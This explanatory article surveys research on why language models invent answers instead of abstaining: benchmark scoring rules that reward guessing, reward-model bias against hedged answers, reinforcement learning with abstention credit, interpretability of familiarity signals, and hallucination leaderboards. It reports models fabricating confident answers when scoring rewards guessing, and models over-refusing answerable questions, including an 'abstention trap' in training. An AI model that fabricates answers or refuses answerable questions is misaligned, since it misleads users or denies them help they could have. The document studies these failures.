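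Some unnecessary refusals come from the labels. If a model recalls a fact only under some wordings, the fact may be labelled unknown, and training on that label teaches the model not to give an answer it has stored. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) replaces the sharp division between known and unknown facts with a score based on several attempts at each question. The score determines how strongly each example affects training, and the model learns to produce a special "I don't know" token when its knowledge is insufficient. Each model also needs its own labels. Goldberg warns that a model trained on another model's answers may learn to abstain on facts it knows but the other model did not.

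The order of fine-tuning can also matter. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that teaching a model first to refuse harmful requests and then to abstain on unknown facts substantially reduced its general abilities and its accuracy on factual questions. The opposite order preserved both.

Whether a model trained to abstain does so may also depend on how the prompt is worded. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts told the model to respond "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers left this instruction out of the test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero. Kang and colleagues' model did abstain on new questions, but those came from the same collection as its training questions, and users' questions may look quite different.

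## How scoring and reinforcement learning reward or discourage guessing

Fine-tuning gives a model answers to imitate, while in reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers and a program or a person scores them. Whether the model learns to abstain depends on how "I don't know" is scored. This matters in the same way for benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models.

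### When a guess pays

Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs *k* points and abstaining earns zero. An answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − *k*(1 − *p*). This is more than zero, and so beats abstaining, when

*p* > *k*/(1 + *k*)

| Penalty *k* | Answering pays above | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score of a random birthday |
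|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | −0.995 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | −2.99 |

Accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, counts a wrong answer the same as an abstention, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. A model that guesses 10,000 unknown birthdays will get about 27 right, instead of the zero it would get by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer.

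The penalty needed to deter blind guessing depends on the question. For a birthday, anything above 1/364 of a point is enough. A multiple-choice question with four options needs more than a third of a point, and a yes-or-no question more than a full point. A test can also deter guessing by giving partial credit for abstaining instead of penalizing errors. A credit of *k*/(1 + *k*) has the same effect as a penalty of *k*, so 0.75 points for "I don't know" is equivalent to a three-point penalty.

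### How popular benchmarks grade "I don't know"

In their 2026 *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards. Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know", including the multiple-choice exams MMLU-Pro and GPQA, the programming test SWE-bench, and the collection of expert-level questions called Humanity's Last Exam. In the tenth, WildBench, a model rates replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations, so an invented answer may outscore "I don't know".

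The sample is small, and several of these benchmarks test mathematics or programming rather than recall. Some less prominent benchmarks reward abstention, and the newer AA-Omniscience deducts a point for each error. But the survey supports the narrower claim that the best-known benchmarks of the time favored guessing.

SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, shows how much the scoring rule matters. It is designed to count errors separately from abstentions, but developers often report only accuracy. Kalai and colleagues used it to compare two OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini. The last two rows of the table show each model's score under the formula.

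| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Abstained | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Points per 100 questions, *k* = 1 | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| Points per 100 questions, *k* = 3 | −46.4 | −209.8 |

o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it makes almost four times as many errors as the other model. Deducting a tenth of a point for each error would reverse the ranking. An earlier comparison published by OpenAI shows the same pattern, with accuracy of 24% for o4-mini and 22% for a version of GPT-5-mini.

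The researchers then told both models that only right answers counted and that they should always guess. GPT-5-mini abstained on just 1.5% of the questions and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%. Per 100 questions, it gave about six more right answers than before and 56 more wrong ones. Most of its earlier abstentions had therefore been on questions it could not answer.

### Stating the penalty in the question

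Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, in which a benchmark states its scoring rule in each question. A prompt might state that each error loses three points, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. They argue that the seriousness of an error varies too much for a model to infer it. For example, inventing the meaning of an acronym is less harmful than inventing the weight limit of an elevator.

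To test the idea, they gave all of SimpleQA to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. (The notes to the code, *Reproducing the experiments*, list GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.) They first asked the questions without any scoring rule. They also tried a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The published scores imply these results:

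| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors, but it also lowered every model's accuracy. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of one point per error, the safeguard raised every model's score, for example from 0.43 to 0.52 for Gemini.

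When the prompt stated a penalty of zero, one, three or nine points, the safeguard improved the scores of all four models at every penalty. The result for zero is less informative because that prompt told models never to abstain, so the researchers replaced the safeguard with a step in which the model picked the better of its two answers. The original safeguard also improved scores under a one-point penalty that the prompt didn't mention, so the penalty alone is enough to change the incentive.

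Stating the penalty also lets a model adjust to it. Grok 4's score without the safeguard rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the prompt mentioned the one-point penalty. All four models abstained more as the stated penalty grew, but not enough. With penalties of three and nine points, each model scored below zero without the safeguard, so it would have scored higher by never answering.

The stated threshold hardly affects how often smaller models abstain. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with three to eight billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. A model that often abstains under an open rubric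 may therefore be responding to the wording rather than the penalty.

Moon also fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on examples with thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but 17% at the 30% threshold, although it should have answered more at the lower threshold. At the 75% threshold, it answered 1% of questions, but over 90% when the prompt also asked for a short reply. Training on four thresholds instead of two made the model answer less as the threshold rose, but asking for a short reply still made it answer questions it would otherwise have declined.

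### From scoreboards to models

The formula and the survey show that popular tests reward guessing, but not that this is why models guess. Kalai and colleagues infer the connection from the fact that developers use benchmark scores to choose training data, algorithms and finished models. OpenAI likewise says that accuracy scoreboards motivate developers to build models that guess.

This is plausible, and OpenAI is in a good position to know, but neither source traces a particular decision to a benchmark score. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini, so accuracy cannot have been the only consideration. Guessing also has other causes. The singleton-rate theorem predicts errors in base models before anyone runs a benchmark, and fine-tuning on unknown answers can teach a model to keep guessing.

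### What raters think of uncertainty

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a program that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new ones. If people reject uncertain answers, the reward model will learn to give such answers lower scores, and training will discourage the language model from expressing uncertainty, even without a benchmark.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) looked for this bias in four datasets used to train reward models. Uncertain phrases such as "I think it's" appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so the raters seem to have disliked hedging but not favored confidence. A reward model trained on this data gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.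 These openings contained no answer, so the differences came entirely from the wording.

Newer reward models have a similar bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, most of them among the best available. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was hedged. When the right answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models also favor responses that end with a high confidence score.

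Fein and colleagues reduced this bias by comparing reward models' internal activity on hedged and plain versions of the same answers, then removing the component that distinguished the two. Afterwards, the models tended to prefer plain wording on questions they judged correctly and hedged wording on those they got wrong.

A hedged answer is still an answer, so these tests don't show how raters treat abstention. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly by showing 599 people a series of 18 responses, some correct and others deliberately false. For most participants, the series also included refusals. People were most satisfied with correct answers, then false ones, then refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. A developer who trained a model on such satisfaction ratings would reward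 it more for false answers than for refusals.

### Training with and without credit for abstention

When a program grades the answers, researchers can change the scoring rule and observe the effect directly. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models on competition mathematics, giving one point for a right answer and nothing for any other response. They tested the models on problems that cannot be solved, for instance because a necessary number is missing. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of one set of these problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other models also declined less often.

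In a second experiment, the researchers made 10% of the training problems unsolvable and gave the point for answering "I don't know" to those. The same model then declined to answer 85% of the unsolvable test problems, while its accuracy on ordinary mathematics tests fell by up to seven percentage points. It also declined to answer 99% of factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located. The researchers did not test it on factual questions that have answers, so it may have learned to decline those too.

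Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, studied the more relevant case, in which the answer exists but the model may lack it. Their training method has a model answer the same question several times and compares the scores:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model answers a question about a stranger's birthday eight times, giving five wrong dates and three abstentions. If wrong answers and abstentions both score −1, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. If one of the five dates were right instead, training would make that date more likely and both the errors and the abstentions less likely. But if abstaining scores 0 and all five dates are wrong, the abstentions have an advantage of about 1.3 and the wrong dates about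 −0.8, so the model learns to abstain.

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeats the comparison and adds its own reward. The table shows closed-book results for the same model, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, on two sets of factual questions.

| Study and questions | Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, CRAG | None | 40.1% | 15.4% | 44.5% |
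| | No credit for abstaining | 42.8% | 0.0% | 57.2% |
| | Right 1, abstain 0, wrong −1 | 38.7% | 45.0% | 16.3% |
| Gao and colleagues, NaturalQuestions | None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| | No credit for abstaining | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| | Right 1, abstain 0, wrong −1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| | KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

When trained without credit for abstaining, both models stopped abstaining completely. This is the best evidence that a scoring rule can make a model guess, because the training runs differed only in that rule. Training without this credit did not always increase errors. On NaturalQuestions, a Qwen2.5 model's error rate rose from 44.5% to 63.0%, but Llama became so much more accurate that its errors fell.

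The three-way reward deducts one point for a wrong answer, so a model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. Wei and colleagues also tried scores of −0.5 and 0.5 for abstaining, which by the same reasoning move the threshold to 25% and 75%. In these tests, where the model could read retrieved documents, raising the threshold from 25% to 50% to 75% increased abstentions from 15.4% to 24.0% to 33.7% and reduced errors from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8%. Right answers fell only slightly at first, from 57.7% to 56.6%, then to 50.5%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that moderate credit for abstaining can greatly reduce errors without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

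As *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out, training with a fixed penalty gives a model a fixed confidence threshold. A medical service and a quiz app would need different ones. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids this by having the model state its confidence *c* with each answer and averaging the reward over many thresholds. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and abstaining *t*, and the system abstains whenever *c* is below *t*. Averaged over all values of *t* from 0 to 1, the expected reward is

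*pc* + (1 − *c*²)/2

where *p* is the true probability that the answer is right. This is highest when *c* = *p*, so the model does best by stating its confidence accurately. Each application can then choose its own threshold.

### Usefulness and excessive refusal

One objection to these methods is that people may not want a chatbot that often abstains. In Nahar and colleagues' study, participants did not think a system that sometimes refused gave more accurate answers than one that always answered. Explaining a refusal made participants more satisfied when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent.

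Satisfaction is an incomplete measure of usefulness, because a false answer may do its harm later. *Relying on the Unreliable* tested what people do when errors are penalized. Participants chose whether to accept an AI system's answer about a country's capital or look it up. Accepting a right answer earned a point, accepting a wrong one lost a point, and looking it up scored zero. When the system sounded confident only if it was right, people soon learned to accept nearly all its confident answers and almost none of its hedged ones. They made the correct choice 97% of the time. Kalai and colleagues reply that a good model should guess when the user asks for a guess and abstain when errors are harmful, but they concede that users rarely say which they want.

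A second objection is that models may learn to refuse questions they could answer. Nahar and colleagues cite the HalluLens benchmark, in which the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had the lowest error rate on the questions it attempted but wrongly refused 56.77% of the answerable ones. Gao and colleagues found that training with the three-way reward could make this worse by driving a model into an "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups of attempts contain only errors and abstentions, which makes abstaining more likely. In one run, the model soon abstained on every question. All its attempts then had the same score, so every advantage was zero and learning stopped. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) also studies this collapse.

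KARL rewards abstaining only if none of the model's attempts at a question is right. If at least one is right, it penalizes abstaining as much as an error. In the first stage of training, half of the questions also use the ordinary accuracy reward, which gives the model time to improve its answers before it learns to abstain. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains models that use search, and instead bases the reward for refusing on the model's estimated chance of success. It lowers that reward when the model starts to refuse too much.

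Training with KARL raised Llama's accuracy by four points and removed more than two-thirds of its errors, but accuracy was 13.6 points lower than with training for accuracy alone. KARL's test of what a model knows can also count a lucky guess as knowledge. If a model guesses blindly eight times at a yes-or-no question, it will almost certainly be right at least once, and KARL would then penalize it for abstaining on a question it knows nothing about.

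The order of training also matters. When Gao and colleagues used only the accuracy reward in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining. The second stage could not restore abstention, because reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the model produces.

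## What happens inside a model when it meets an unfamiliar name

Training can teach a model to abstain when it lacks a fact only if something inside the model distinguishes the facts it lacks from the facts it has. Since 2024, researchers have found internal signals that track whether a name is familiar, and changing these signals can make a model abstain or invent an answer. But a model can recognize a name without having the fact a user asks for.

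### Finding a signal and testing it

A model represents each token in a question as a list of a few thousand numbers, which every layer of the network updates. A concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists, meaning a particular pattern of increases and decreases in the numbers. The further a list extends in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

The simplest way to find a direction is a linear probe. Researchers collect the lists for many labelled examples, such as right and wrong answers, and fit the weights *w* and the constant *b* in

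*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

so that *p* is close to 1 for wrong answers and close to 0 for right ones. Here *h* is the list of numbers, and σ is the S-shaped function from Smith and colleagues' formula.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild each list *x* as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

*x* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*

For any one token, nearly all the strengths *a* are zero. Researchers label each signal by looking at the texts for which its strength is high.

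To test whether a signal affects the answer, researchers change it while the model is running. They strengthen it by adding a multiple α of its direction *d* to the model's activations *x*, giving *x* + α*d*. They suppress it by subtracting the direction or by altering the model's weights so that no layer can write to it. If the answer changes, and random directions of the same size don't have this effect, the signal can influence the answer.

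### Signals for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such signals in the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2, and repeated the work on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They took thousands of basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, such as a film's director and release date, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They excluded all other entities.

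For each signal, they compared how often it was active on known and unknown names. One signal was active mainly on known names of all four kinds, and another mainly on unknown ones. In the smaller Gemma, "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men* activate the first signal, while "Michael Joordan" and *20 Angry Men* activate the second. Both signals are noisy. On 283 songs released after the models' training cutoffs, the unknown-name signal was active for 53% to 76% of titles, depending on the model, and the known-name signal for 6% to 22%.

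The researchers then asked the chat versions 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-name signal made the smaller Gemma abstain on nearly all of them, and removing that signal's direction from the weights made the model abstain much less often. The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, but invented an answer when the researchers strengthened the known-name signal. Overall, however, strengthening the known-name signal reduced abstention only slightly in the smaller Gemma and not at all in Llama.

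Strengthening a signal can change a model's answer without proving that the model normally relies on that signal. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) makes this distinction in an audit of these two signals. The additions were about twice as large as the model's entire normal activity at that point, and the result depended on how much was added. Asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the smaller Gemma wrongly answered Berlin. It abstained when the researchers added a moderate amount of the unknown-name signal, but with more it called Barnhorst a soccer player, and with still more it got his name wrong. The removal experiment is better evidence of what the model normally relies on, because it takes away something the model already had.

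The signals also affect how the model looks up facts. Some of Gemma's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, copy attributes from a name to the end of the question. For "Kawhi Leonard", they make "NBA" and "Clippers" more probable. These heads attend less to unknown names, and strengthening the unknown-name signal reduced their attention even to known names. Dang and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning on unknown facts reduced attention to people's names.

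Ferrando and colleagues found the signals in base models, and the same signals changed how often the chat versions declined to answer. Pretraining therefore seems to produce the signals, and post-training seems to connect them to refusal. This connection is limited, since Gemma still leaned towards "Yes" when asked whether it was sure it knew an unknown entity.

### A refusal that familiarity switches off

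Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They replaced part of the network with a more readable substitute made of 30 million features, which are signals much like those of a sparse autoencoder. For a given question, they traced which features raised or lowered others, then tested their explanation by changing those features in the original model.

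When Haiku continued text as a base model would, it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asked which sport Batkin plays, it replied that it could not find a definitive record of him. Researchers traced this reply to "can't answer" features, which seem to be active by default for any question in the chat format. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. Other features make the model more likely to name a sport, but their effect is too weak to change the reply.

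For Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" ones. Haiku then answers "Basketball". When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, Haiku named seemingly random sports, including chess. When they suppressed those features for Jordan, Haiku sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport.

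The mechanism fails when the name is familiar but the fact is missing. When asked for one paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study. The "known answer" features were inactive for Batson but weakly active for Karpathy, which was enough to prevent a refusal. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer about Karpathy too. The experiment doesn't show whether Haiku had stored the title of a real Karpathy paper, so it may have lacked the title or failed to recall it.

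This account of Haiku is incomplete. Activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan, although the explanation suggests it would, and most interventions had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity. The method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. It also takes the model's attention as given, so it cannot detect an effect like the one Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma.

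### A familiar name without the fact

A model may have learned an actor's films but not the actor's birthday, so the familiarity of the name cannot be a good guide to whether the model can answer both questions. For a complete stranger, low familiarity correctly leads to abstention. For Albert Einstein, the model has learned most of the facts that people ask about. People between these extremes have names familiar enough to prevent abstention, but the model lacks many facts about them. Ferrando and colleagues' experiment provides the least evidence about these cases because it excluded entities for which the model got only one attribute right.

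*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) measured familiarity and factual reliability separately in Bielik, a family of Polish models. Simple statistics of the models' internal activity separated familiar from unfamiliar names with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98 at every model size. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random example of one group above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. As the models got larger, the number of familiar athletes they were reliable about rose from 0 to only 19 out of 42, but the statistics did not track this change. Only two of the models' 2,520 answers were "I don't know." Even a nearly perfect familiarity signal is evidently of little use if post-training has not taught the model to use it to decide when to abstain.

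*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of wrong answer. A model with no information about Brenda Johnston may guess that she was born in Portland. It may also give Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago, because the two names often appear together. To tell these apart, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the answer probabilities changed. They called an error "associated" with the name if the change was larger than the average for right answers, and "unassociated" otherwise.

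They then tried to tell each kind of error from right answers. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

| What the detector used | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Internal state at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Internal state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

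Some of this difference follows from the definition, since associated errors depend on the name just as right answers do. But the difference also affects how well a model can be trained to abstain. After the researchers trained the model to abstain on unassociated errors, it abstained on 82% of new ones. It abstained on only 28% of associated errors, about the same as the rate for right answers, 29.5%. Training on associated errors instead raised abstention on new associated errors to only 33%.

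Even for subjects in the top third of the popularity scale, Llama got only 52% of questions right before this training, with 14% associated errors and 34% unassociated ones. If the abstention rates above applied equally to all subjects, the training would leave about 16 errors per 100 questions about popular subjects, 10 of them associated, and about 18 per 100 about the least popular subjects, nearly all unassociated. So partly known subjects don't necessarily produce more errors. They may still be the riskiest, because their errors are harder to detect and are mixed with right answers that give users reason to trust the model.

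The wrong answers also tend to be plausible. In *Popular but Wrong* (2025), 40% to 70% of wrong answers named something better known than the right answer, such as a more famous film director. Between 20% and 40% named something that appears with the subject more often than the right answer does. Sometimes the right answer is present inside the model too. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), Ruscio and Thompson could often read its first token from a model's middle layers, although the model then output a different token.

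### Follow-ups and complications

Outside researchers cannot inspect the internal states of the leading closed models, but they can ask the models whether a name is familiar. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognize a specific person for 14% to 20% of made-up names. False recognition of this kind could switch off a refusal, though the test cannot show whether it does.

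The signals also respond to things other than what the model knows. A post in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports that asking a Haiku model to role-play as a child strengthened an "I don't know" feature, even though the model could normally answer the question.

Other work has tried to locate the source of fabrication in individual neurons, the basic units of the network. *H-Neurons* (2025) used a probe to identify a small set of neurons that predict hallucinations, and linked them to over-compliance, a broader tendency to go along with any prompt. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) confirmed that such neurons predict errors and that suppressing them changes accuracy. But no neuron was selected on all three question sets, and the selected neurons seemed to be a sample from a larger group that carries the same information.

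Changing a signal can also make a model worse while appearing to work. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, strengthening or suppressing a single feature did not improve the model's choice of when to refuse. Suppressing 200 features had a much larger effect than suppressing 200 random ones, which looked like success until the answers were checked. Wrong answers about known entities had risen from 62% to 77%, and right ones had fallen from 8% to zero.

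### Detectors that read internal states

A developer could instead leave the signals unchanged and use them to flag doubtful answers. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model is writing. Claude, with web search, labelled the training examples. The best probe, whose training also slightly changed the model, had an AUROC of 0.90 on long answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies across repeated answers, scored 0.71. The probe did as well on medical questions (0.91), which were not in its training data, and nearly as well on mathematics (0.88).

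These scores are less impressive in practice. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of correct entities, the probe caught 72% of the invented ones. If one entity in ten were invented, the probe would correctly flag 72 of every 1,000 entities and wrongly flag 90. Obeso and colleagues also used probes to stop doubtful answers to short factual questions, but reducing fabrication meaningfully meant blocking about half of the right answers too.

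The probes worked almost as well on text that a different model had written. The reading model's internal states cannot contain a record of what the writing model had stored, so the probes must respond at least partly to whether the reading model represents the text as doubtful. This makes the probes more widely useful, but weaker evidence that a model has access to the limits of its own knowledge.

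Detectors' performance on new kinds of questions varies widely between studies. *ICR Probe* (2025) trained three detectors on one dataset and tested them on others, where their AUROC fell by an average of 9% to 12%. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) found that several detectors did little better than chance outside their training data. On the original benchmark, a rule that flagged every answer to one type of task had an AUROC of 0.71, almost as good as a sophisticated detector's 0.73. Most of these tests concerned answers about documents in the prompt, so they provide little direct evidence about closed-book questions.

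Results from one model family may not carry over to another. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared Llama, which refused 62.9% of one set of questions, with Qwen3, which refused 1.7%. A probe that used the model's internal states predicted failures better than the prompt alone did, and the improvement was up to 5.7 times as large for Llama as for Qwen3. About 83% of Llama's improvement remained when the study excluded refusals, which it had otherwise counted as failures. The probe was therefore not just detecting that Llama was about to refuse, and Llama's internal states also helped to separate right answers from wrong ones.

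## How deployed models behave when they lack the answer

Companies train their models on much of the same web text, but the models differ widely in how often they abstain from answering. Accuracy scores don't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions, so Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built a benchmark called AA-Omniscience that counts them separately.

### How AA-Omniscience counts answers

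The original version of the test in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. A program running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or dropped ambiguous ones. The researchers also tried the questions on leading models to make sure the final set was hard. One question is which county contained the farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case.

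Models answer without search or documents, and the prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A grading model then marks each response as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. When the right figure is 24.8, for example, "25" is partly right and "28.0" is wrong. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of right, partly right, wrong and unattempted responses, then

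net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*)/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*)

The net score deducts one point per error, so answering raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 50% confident. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among wrong answers and abstentions combined. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on the other 20, its net score is 40 and its hallucination rate is 50%, although only 20% of its responses are wrong.

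Some of the wrong responses are not fabrications. The grader rejects "1.5" when the correct answer is software version 1.5.0, and a model may also repeat a falsehood from its training text. The questions are also much harder than most of what people ask a chatbot, so these figures don't measure how often models are wrong in everyday use.

### From November 2025 to December 2026

When Artificial Analysis launched the benchmark in November 2025, only three of 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones, so a model that refused every question would have come fourth with a net score of zero. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%, so about 39% and 49% of all their responses were wrong.

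Over the next months, models' accuracy improved faster than their tendency to decline questions they couldn't answer. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model at its release, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%, so about 37 of every 100 responses were wrong. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (September 2026) gives OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra an accuracy of 63% and a hallucination rate of 51%, or about 19 wrong responses per 100.

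In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, which removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it. The table combines the early December leaderboard from *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with launch results from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), both by Artificial Analysis. Some of the shares are calculated from the published figures.

| Model and reasoning effort | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
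|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy and the highest net score on the leaderboard. But when it doesn't get a question right, it gives a wrong answer more than half the time. Gemini 4 Carbon gets 21 fewer questions right per 100 but makes fewer than half as many errors.

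The hallucination rate can mislead if read alone. Fable has a higher rate than Claude Opus 5.5, yet it makes fewer errors. It misses only 21 questions per 100, so its 12 errors are more than half of its misses. Models also miss different questions, and a model that knows more misses only the harder ones. A fairer comparison of restraint would use only questions that both models miss.

Hallucination rates can also vary with reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model writes before it answers. Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 4% at medium effort in early December, the lowest on the leaderboard, compared with 11% at high effort at launch. More reasoning may help the model recall some facts, but it may also produce plausible candidates that the model then gives as answers. Whether the extra effort was worthwhile depends on how many more right answers it produced, which hallucination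 rates don't measure.

### What knowledge and restraint cost

The amount of information a model has learned does not determine how often it invents answers when it lacks the correct one. LFM3-1.7B has 1.7 billion parameters and can store only a small part of the information Fable has stored, but its hallucination rate of 8% is the third lowest on the leaderboard. GPT-5.5 had record accuracy but rarely declined to answer when it lacked the correct answer. Jackson and colleagues found that larger open models were more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

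A model needs more parameters and more training on the relevant text to know more. Abstaining when unsure takes little of its capacity, but a cautious model also abstains on some questions it would have got right. The number of right answers lost this way may be small, since GPT-5-mini gained few when researchers told it to always guess. Nobody has published the same test for Gemini 4 Carbon, which may abstain on more questions whose answers it could recall.

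On the original version of the benchmark, Gemini 4 Argon gave about 13 fewer right answers and 11 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than GPT-6 Astra. Their net scores were nearly equal, at 42 for Argon and 43 for Astra. A user would probably prefer Astra if they could check every answer, and Argon otherwise.

The same choice arises between Fable and Carbon. If each error loses a model *k* points, Fable scores 79 − 12*k* and Carbon about 58 − 4.6*k*, so Carbon overtakes Fable when *k* exceeds about three. In medicine or law, an error may well do more harm than three right answers do good. This calculation assumes that the penalty doesn't change which questions each model answers, although a model might abstain more if the prompt stated a higher penalty.

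Artificial Analysis counts accuracy and the hallucination rate separately in its overall index of model ability, instead of using the net score. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy contributes 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate contributes another 5%. Fable therefore earns about 10.0 of these 15 points and Carbon about 10.3, although Fable's net score is 13 points higher.

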